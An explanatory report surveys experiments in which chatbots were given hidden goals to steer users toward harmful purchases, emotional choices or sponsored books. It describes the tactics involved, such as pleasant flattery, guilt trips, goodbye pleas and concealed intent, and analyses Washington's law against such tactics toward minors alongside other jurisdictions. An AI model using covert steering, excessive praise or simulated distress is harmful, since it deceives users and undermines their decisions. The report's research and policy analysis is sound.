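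Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness trackers were a suspiciously cheap one that buyers could only pre-order, an over-budget one with needless features, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. For emotional troubles, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

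People using a neutral chatbot moved to a harmful option in 28 percent of the financial decisions (the paper's abstract gives 36 percent). The rate was 61 percent with a chatbot that secretly promoted one of the harmful options, and 60 percent with one that also had a list of psychological strategies. In the emotional decisions, the rates for the same three chatbots were 13, 42 and 42 percent. These figures include people who switched from one harmful option to another.

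The hidden goal made a large difference, but the experiment detected no effect from the list of emotional tactics. With about 39 people in each group and three decisions per person, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

However, the chatbot without the list still had psychological tactics to draw on. It had a description of the user's personality and instructions to consider the user's emotions and weaknesses before each reply. Models like GPT-4o have also learned from human writing, which contains plenty of charm and guilt trips. The result therefore suggests that a company needn't supply a list, but it doesn't show that the listed tactics are ineffective.

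The chatbot with the list used pleasant tactics far more often than guilt. In emotional conversations, 46 percent of its replies used what Sabour and colleagues call pleasure induction, and 5 percent used a guilt trip. In financial conversations, the shares were 30 and 2 percent, and the chatbot relied more on diversion and justification.

The list of tactics may also have made the chatbot's hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial group, 29 percent of participants whose chatbot had the list mentioned, without being asked, that the chatbot seemed to have an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those whose chatbot had only the goal. That is a difference of about six people, though, and most participants with either chatbot called it helpful.

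### A larger test at Google DeepMind

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had the company's Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements.

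One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them. A second group's chatbot had the same kind of goal but was also told to use particular manipulative cues. A third group had no chatbot and read cards with arguments that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could put some of their bonus payment towards a campaign, an investment or a trial of the supplement. They didn't know that the campaigns and products were fictitious.

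The researchers looked for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, pressure to conform and false urgency. Praise was not among them. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, where the chatbot with manipulative instructions used at least one in 30.3 percent of its replies and the other chatbot did so in 8.8 percent.

The table gives the share of people who responded to the chatbot or the cards in the intended way, calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the opposite side, and "became surer" covers the rest.

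| Topic and outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
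| Health: became surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy questions, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the rate of cues but hardly changed what people believed or did. They clearly affected how many people became more confident in an investment and how many changed their minds about a supplement.

The health result may have little to do with manipulation. On health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about the topic made it dull and repetitive. Participants rated the chatbot with manipulative instructions as more knowledgeable, at 3.32 out of 5 against 2.78. Those instructions may mainly have led it to argue its case properly.

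### Guilt, fear and blame

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were persuaded more often when a conversation contained a particular cue. Appeals to guilt and fear were among the most frequent cues, but people who encountered them were less likely to adopt the chatbot's position or act on it. People more often changed their beliefs when the chatbot maligned another group or cast doubt on information from the people and institutions around them. The paper's discussion of these correlations gives no result for pressure to conform.

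Guilt may backfire, which would fit the farewell experiments, where a guilt-laden plea was among the replies people resented most. But the correlation could also arise because a chatbot turns to guilt when its arguments are failing, in which case the user's resistance caused the guilt trip. The paper presents these correlations as exploratory and does not correct them for the number of comparisons made.

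The count of cues is also uncertain. A language model counted them, and its labels matched those of experts on about 95 percent of clear examples but matched those of ordinary readers on only 57 percent of a set of difficult ones. For example, telling someone that a policy will hurt poor families can be an appeal to guilt or simply a reason to oppose the policy.

### Steering shoppers

The earlier paper *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot could steer people without an elaborate list of tactics. Participants chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, which was told to favour one product subtly and not to lie.

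Werner and colleagues compared people whom the assistant had steered towards different products. They estimated that about 36 percent would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. About 39 percent of participants didn't notice the steering. The assistant also influenced those who did, though less strongly. The purchase was imaginary, so a poor choice cost participants nothing.

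In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

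| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to take them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same as the third, but hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

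The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias gets a zero.

Placing the books first had little effect, so most of the chatbot's influence must have come from its words. When the researchers told it to hide its intent, its advantage over a random choice fell by about half. A company would therefore have to give up some sales to make its chatbot's intent harder to spot. Being open had a smaller effect, since a label and a warning lowered the rate by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The five models didn't differ detectably, which makes it less likely that the results of the older experiments were specific to GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

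Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else, and when they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest and steering readers toward them did little harm, but a real shop would promote the books that earned it the most.

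### Whether facts do the work

If emotional tactics add so little, the main rival explanation for why these chatbots persuade is that they give a great many reasons, all supporting the same side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation in conversations about political issues between language models and 76,977 British adults.

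The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. One was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, draw the user out before arguing, or show that other people agreed. A basic version was only to be as persuasive as possible.

The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic version. Appealing to the user's values and encouraging the user to talk both did worse than the basic version. Across all the chatbots, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Tailoring the conversation to the individual user added less than a point.

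When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In a separate test, the researchers told a model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the instructions but did not vary the number of claims independently, so a model that makes more claims may also persuade because it seems better informed or more attentive. Even so, this evidence is much stronger than any for guilt or shame. The explanation also fits the policy conversations at Google DeepMind, where a large increase in the number of manipulative cues had almost no effect. It may well fit the bookshop too, where readers knew little about most of the books and depended on the chatbot's account of them.

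The case is weaker for personal advice. Hackenburg and colleagues studied political questions, on which a model can produce almost unlimited statistics. There are far fewer facts to cite about whether someone should make up with a friend. Yet in the emotional decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, the hidden goal raised the rate of harmful choices by about 30 points, nearly as much as in the financial ones. The chatbot with a list of tactics used almost half of its replies in the emotional conversations to make people feel good. It may have persuaded them with pleasant feelings, one-sided advice or both.

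Praise also remains largely untested. Neither Google DeepMind's eight cues nor the political study's eight instructions included it. A chatbot without a list of tactics may praise people anyway, as the one in the career-counselling trial did in half of its turns. Testing the effect of praise would take two chatbots with the same hidden goal and the same arguments, only one of which praised people. In the experiments on quarrels, endorsement swayed people but a warm tone didn't, which suggests that the content of the advice matters more than the compliments. However, those chatbots weren't trying to sell anything.

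A chatbot that relies on facts can still take away the user's control over a decision. The 2024 shopping assistant had instructions not to lie and may have used no praise or shame, but it gave customers reasons selected to serve someone else's interest. Susser defines manipulation as hidden influence, which includes this case. The definition also covers the chatbots that Shen and colleagues gave goals meant to benefit the user, because those users didn't know about the goals either.

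## A Washington State law against excessive praise and simulated guilt

From 1 January 2027, House Bill 2225 will require companies that offer companion chatbots in Washington State to prevent the chatbots from using certain emotional tactics on minors. The law is binding, whereas developers can change their own rules on flattery at any time. Governor Bob Ferguson requested the bill, which passed the Senate by 43 votes to 5 and the House by 74 to 21. He signed it on 24 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

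The legislators were responding mainly to the deaths of teenagers. *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (Sanford, 2026) describes a 14-year-old boy who, according to legal filings, shot himself shortly after a Character.AI chatbot told him to "please come home to me as soon as possible". At a House hearing in January, Katie Davis, co-director of the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, said new manipulative designs were keeping teenagers talking to AI companions about very personal matters.

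### Which chatbots and which users

The final text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, whether or not the company sells them as friends. ChatGPT probably qualifies because it can remember earlier conversations. Sanford named it, along with Gemini and Character.ai, when the bill was still in committee.

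The law exempts four kinds of product: bots used only for business purposes such as customer service, video game characters that can talk only about the game, voice-controlled speakers, and narrow teaching tools for schools. A customer-service bot can lose its exemption if it builds a relationship with customers and stirs their emotions, and a teaching tool loses its exemption if it offers open-ended companionship.

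The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) was originally narrower. It counted a chatbot as a companion only if the chatbot remembered the user, kept up a personal dialogue and asked unprompted personal or emotional questions. Jon Pincus, who runs a newsletter called the Nexus of Privacy, told legislators in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that a developer could escape the law by having its chatbot make leading statements instead of asking questions. The House later replaced the three conditions with the broader test.

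Operators, the companies that make a chatbot available, must tell users of every age that it isn't human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. They must also have a procedure for users of any age who mention suicide or self-harm. The rules on emotional tactics protect only people under 18, and only if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor or the chatbot is "directed to minors". In those cases, operators must repeat the disclosure every hour.

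The law doesn't define "knows". A version from January 2026, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), defined it broadly, including an age the user gave for the account, an age mentioned in a chat that the operator could read, and any age the operator had assigned to the user for marketing. The House removed this definition before passing the bill. If a girl typed "I'm 15" during a conversation, the operator would have counted as knowing her age under the January text. Under the final text, her lawyer would have to argue that a company knows whatever is stored on its servers, and the company could answer that no employee read the sentence.

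In *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), BakerHostetler, which advises businesses, expects courts to hear both broad and narrow interpretations. It adds that operators have no duty to find out or verify anyone's age. The law also doesn't define "directed to minors", so it's unclear whether a chatbot that plays a cartoon schoolgirl is directed to minors or to adults who like cartoons.

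### The eight techniques

The law calls the tactics "manipulative engagement techniques" and describes them as causing the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. It lists eight, most with a further condition.

| Technique | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Reminding or prompting the user to come back | The user is to come back for emotional support or companionship |
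| Excessive praise | It is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" |
| Imitating a romantic partner or building a romantic bond | None |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | The user has indicated a wish to end the chat, use the app less or delete the account |
| Promoting isolation from family or friends, exclusive reliance on the chatbot or similar dependence | The output is designed to do this |
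| Encouraging a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults | None |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | The statement is designed to do this |
| Asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending | The chatbot presents the spending as necessary to keep the relationship going |

The original bill listed only prompts to return, excessive praise, and simulated distress at a goodbye. The January version added romance, and the House then added the last four items. The list isn't exhaustive, since the word "including" introduces it, and BakerHostetler advises companies to be wary of behavior that resembles the listed items.

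The word "designed" could limit what the clause on praise covers. In another statement to the legislature, *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, Pincus cited the flattering version of GPT-4o as an example of chatbot makers manipulating users. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have designed that flattery, which came from training on users' reactions, so it might not have violated the clause even if every user had been a minor. A lawyer could reply that a company designs a product when it chooses among versions, and that OpenAI chose one that brought people back more often.

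The clause on goodbyes has no such requirement, which makes it easier to apply to a language model that learned to plead from romantic fiction. Its wording is odd, though, because it forbids a chatbot to simulate feelings of guilt, whereas a pleading chatbot usually pretends to be hurt, which is supposed to make the user feel guilty. "I'm so lonely without you" is covered because it simulates loneliness. "You promised you'd finish this story tonight" simulates no feeling, yet it could make a conscientious teenager feel guilty. A court would probably have to apply the clause about discouraging breaks to that sentence, or rely on the list not being exhaustive.

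### From a flat ban to reasonable measures

The first two versions of the bill required operators to "prohibit" the techniques. The final law requires operators to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit" them, wording the House added when it lengthened the list.

If a companion app's model responded to one in a thousand goodbyes with a plea to stay, and minors said goodbye to it 50,000 times a day, it would produce about 50 such pleas to minors a day. Under the earlier wording, each could have been a violation. Because language models are never entirely predictable, excluding minors might have been the only sure way to avoid violations. Under the final wording, compliance depends on whether the company took reasonable steps, judged by its instructions to the model, its testing before release and its response to complaints.

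The legislature left open which steps are enough. A company could hardly call its measures reasonable if it had never tested how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye, since De Freitas and colleagues tested this in six apps with a simple script. A company that tests every release, filters replies and corrects failures within days would have a good defence, even if one girl still received a heartbreaking message. She would then have no remedy under this part of the law, which is a drawback of the softer standard. But a strict standard might have left her without any chatbot, which some parents would not mind.

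### Four messages to a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to Mia, a companion chatbot, and gave her true age when she signed up. The table shows how the law would apply to four invented messages if the operator took no precautions.

| Message | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You spotted the sign error yourself, and the rest of the proof now works. Well done." | She has corrected her algebra homework | Not covered |
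| "You're the most brilliant person I've ever talked to. Nobody else thinks like you. Tell me more!" | The operator's software triggers such praise when a user's replies get shorter | Covered |
| "Please don't go. It gets so lonely here when you leave." | She has just typed that she has to go to dinner | Clearly covered |
| "Your 41-day streak with Mia ends at midnight." | A notification on her phone at nine in the evening | Arguable |

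The homework message is contingent praise, since it names something she did. It might make her like Mia a little more, as praise from a teacher would, but it isn't excessive. If the same message came from a school-provided algebra tutor that discusses only algebra, the law wouldn't apply to the product.

The law covers the lavish message because of its timing. Software that praises users when their interest flags is designed to prolong use, and the company's code would prove it. The case would be arguable if there were no such code and a language model produced the same sentences unprompted. The praise would still be excessive, but the girl's lawyer would have to show that it was designed to prolong use. The best evidence might be an internal test in which the company compared a warmer model with a cooler one and kept the one that teenagers used longer.

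The plea fits the clause on goodbyes almost word for word, whether or not anybody meant the chatbot to plead. A reply such as "Before you go, there's one more thing I want to tell you" would be much harder to challenge because it doesn't simulate distress. In the farewell experiments, such hints kept people longer than any plea did. The clause therefore fits the replies people resent most better than the ones that keep them longest.

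The streak reminder could fall under two clauses. It prompts her to return, but the law forbids this only if she is to return for emotional support or companionship, and the message mentions neither. It may also suggest that she "needs to return frequently", since a streak survives only if she comes back every day. The operator would answer that the notification states a fact about a game, and that the law's list does not include streaks, points or levels. The result may depend on how much the character is involved. "Mia is waiting, don't break your streak!" prompts her to return for company, and the operator would probably lose. The law does not cover streaks in a language course without a companion chatbot, even if the course's owl mascot reproaches the user.

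### Who can sue

A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so both the state attorney general and private individuals can sue. According to BakerHostetler, private plaintiffs can ask for an injunction and actual damages, and a judge may increase the damages up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000.

The Consumer Protection Act lets private plaintiffs sue only if they suffered an injury to their "business or property", and Washington's courts don't count emotional distress. Sanford (2026) describes a broader right in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*, reporting that anyone who feels a company isn't complying can sue. A girl who spent $60 on presents because Mia said their friendship depended on them has lost money and could sue. If a free chatbot's pleading kept her up until two in the morning, she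 has probably suffered no injury that the act covers. The attorney general could still bring a case without proving such an injury.

Private lawsuits were nevertheless among the most disputed parts of the bill. Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association told legislators that the bill made companies liable for human behavior they don't control, and warned against basing laws on "rare, horrific outliers". Pincus considered private suits essential because the attorney general's office was short of money, and he urged legislators to reject two amendments that he thought would weaken enforcement.

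Nobody can sue under the new rules before January 2027, but families have already sued chatbot companies under older laws. OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), an NPR investigation, counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots by September 2026. Character.AI settled several of them in January 2026, including the one over the 14-year-old's death.

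Character.AI may have a new owner by the time the law applies to it. The company stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The attorneys general of Washington State, 40 other states and the District of Columbia have since objected to the sale of its users' data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The stored chats contain what children told characters they trusted, which would help anyone who wanted to manipulate those children's feelings again.

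### Whether "excessive praise" is too vague

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made the main objection in its testimony of 26 February 2026, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*. It argued that nobody can test a product against terms like "excessive praise" and "suggestive dialogue". Courts would have to judge tone, context and intent case by case, it said, and companies that couldn't predict the rulings would restrict harmless conversations too.

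Suppose a chatbot tells a shy boy that his first poem is wonderful. Whether that is excessive depends on the poem, how often the chatbot gives such praise, and perhaps how much encouragement he gets elsewhere. A company can't examine each case, so its lawyers might prefer a chatbot that is curt with every teenager.

The foundation instead wanted rules about concrete features. It also wanted a defence for companies that disclose that the chatbot is an AI, stop it from claiming to be human and have a procedure for suicidal users. But its draft amendment excludes violations of the clauses on suggestive dialogue and manipulative techniques from that defence, so the defence would not have protected companies against claims about excessive praise.

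The final wording answers part of the objection. It covers only praise designed to create attachment or prolong use, and a company that took reasonable measures has complied even if a court later finds a compliment excessive. OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules against flattery, so they can't easily argue that the idea is meaningless. But getting a model to follow a rule is harder than understanding it. The career-counselling chatbot praised people in half of its turns despite its instructions. The clause on praise is also still vaguer than the one on goodbyes, which applies at a specific moment, when the user wants to leave.

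The foundation also predicted that companies would check users' ages, because their duties grow once they know a user is a minor and the bill doesn't explain how much they must do to find out. They might collect more personal information than they need, or restrict lawful services for everyone.

Pincus drew the opposite conclusion from the same text. In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, written for a hearing on the Senate's version, he praised the bill for avoiding age verification, because an operator that doesn't know a user's age has no duty to find out. He wanted the ban on manipulative techniques to cover all users, which would protect vulnerable adults and make age irrelevant.

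Pincus seems to have the better reading of the law. For a general chatbot, the duties apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor, so the law gives the operator a reason to ask less about age. If a chatbot is directed to minors, the duties apply whatever the operator knows. The foundation's prediction is more plausible for a company that wants to sell romantic role-play to adults, which remains legal, but fears a court will later decide it "knew" some users were 16. That company could protect itself by checking every user's age.

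The legislature limited the restriction to minors. It also declined to adopt another of Pincus's proposals, which would have forbidden chatbots to call themselves "I". He regards the use of "I" as their most powerful manipulative technique.

### Oregon and California

Oregon enacted a similar law, Senate Bill 1546, on 31 March 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as Washington's. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), a chart by an AI policy analyst, compares both laws with California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026.

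Oregon's law covers fewer products than Washington's because its definition of a companion resembles the one Washington abandoned, including the criterion about unprompted emotional questions. But it protects more young people among users of those products, because its duties apply when an operator knows "or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, such as when a girl mentions her tenth-grade biology test.

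Oregon's wording deals better with goodbyes. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and any other attempt to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". That would include the reproach about the unfinished story. Oregon has no clause about excessive praise, but it restricts "variable rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behavior or maximize engagement. This restriction would probably cover the software that praised the girl when her replies got shorter, but probably not her streak, since a streak is entirely predictable.

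California's law has no rules on praise, guilt or rewards. It requires operators to tell known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and to prevent some sexual content. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards, but the legislature removed that provision.

Suing is easier in both of these states than in Washington. Injured people there can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is higher, and Oregon expressly accepts injuries other than lost money or property. A teenager whom a chatbot shamed into staying might therefore have a better claim in Oregon, even though Washington prohibits more tactics.

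Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). NPR found that technology companies helped draft many of the state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Companies could also challenge such laws as restrictions on speech. Gluck thinks that Oregon's limits on what chatbots may tell minors could raise First Amendment problems. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of the lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death, and the settlement ended that case before a higher court could rule. In November 2026, the trade group NetChoice sued New York over warnings that social media sites must display (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Washington's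 notice that a chatbot isn't human should be easier to defend than a warning that discourages people from using a product, because it only states a fact. The ban on excessive praise would be harder to defend than the notice because it depends on what the chatbot tells the user.

### China's measures

China regulates the same conduct for adults as well as children. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction services. The measures took effect on 15 July and forbid providers to emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, pander to them excessively, or make them emotionally dependent in ways that damage their real relationships. They also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors.

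China's phrase "pandering excessively" is no more precise than Washington's "excessive praise", but the Chinese regulator mostly decides what it means, and a company that wants to stay in business has good reason to adopt the regulator's view. In Washington, a company can ask a court to interpret the law, and private plaintiffs can test the wording by suing.

The Chinese regulator's December 2025 draft was more practical about goodbyes. It required companion services to offer an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by button or keyword. An inspector could check compliance without judging a chatbot's tone, and the rule would stop chatbots from delaying a user's exit by arousing curiosity or by pleading loneliness.

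### European rules

The European Union has no law on companion chatbots, but several general laws cover parts of what they do. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public. A site where people publish characters for others to talk to may qualify, while an app that gives each user one private companion probably doesn't. Small companies are exempt, and Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

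The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive selling. Its blacklist includes one appeal to guilt, which is explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy. A chatbot that claims it will fade away unless the user subscribes makes much the same appeal, but it has no livelihood to lose, so a court would probably have to use the directive's general rules.

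The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, describes a pattern called "emotional steering" in guidelines on social media that it completed in 2023. The term covers words or images that present information so positively that users feel good or safe, or so negatively that they feel scared or guilty. It therefore includes both praise and shame, which few classifications of dark patterns put under one heading. But the guidelines concern choices about personal data, such as how much to reveal in a profile or whether to delete an account, so they would be relevant to Mia's plea at dinner time only if the girl were trying to delete her account.

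The AI Act applies to chatbots directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability because of age. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans also cover systems that have the effect of distorting behavior, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the company intended it. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. A plea that delays a girl's dinner by a minute falls far short of it, but months of messages that turn her against her family might qualify.

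Europe's advice is clearer on the streak reminder than on the other three messages. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act recommend that platforms turn off streaks and push notifications for minors by default. The guidelines aren't binding and apply only to platforms.

The Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to close some of these gaps, and in 2025 it consulted the public on subjects including dark patterns and addictive design. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. Washington's rules on praise and pleading will therefore apply well before any European equivalent.
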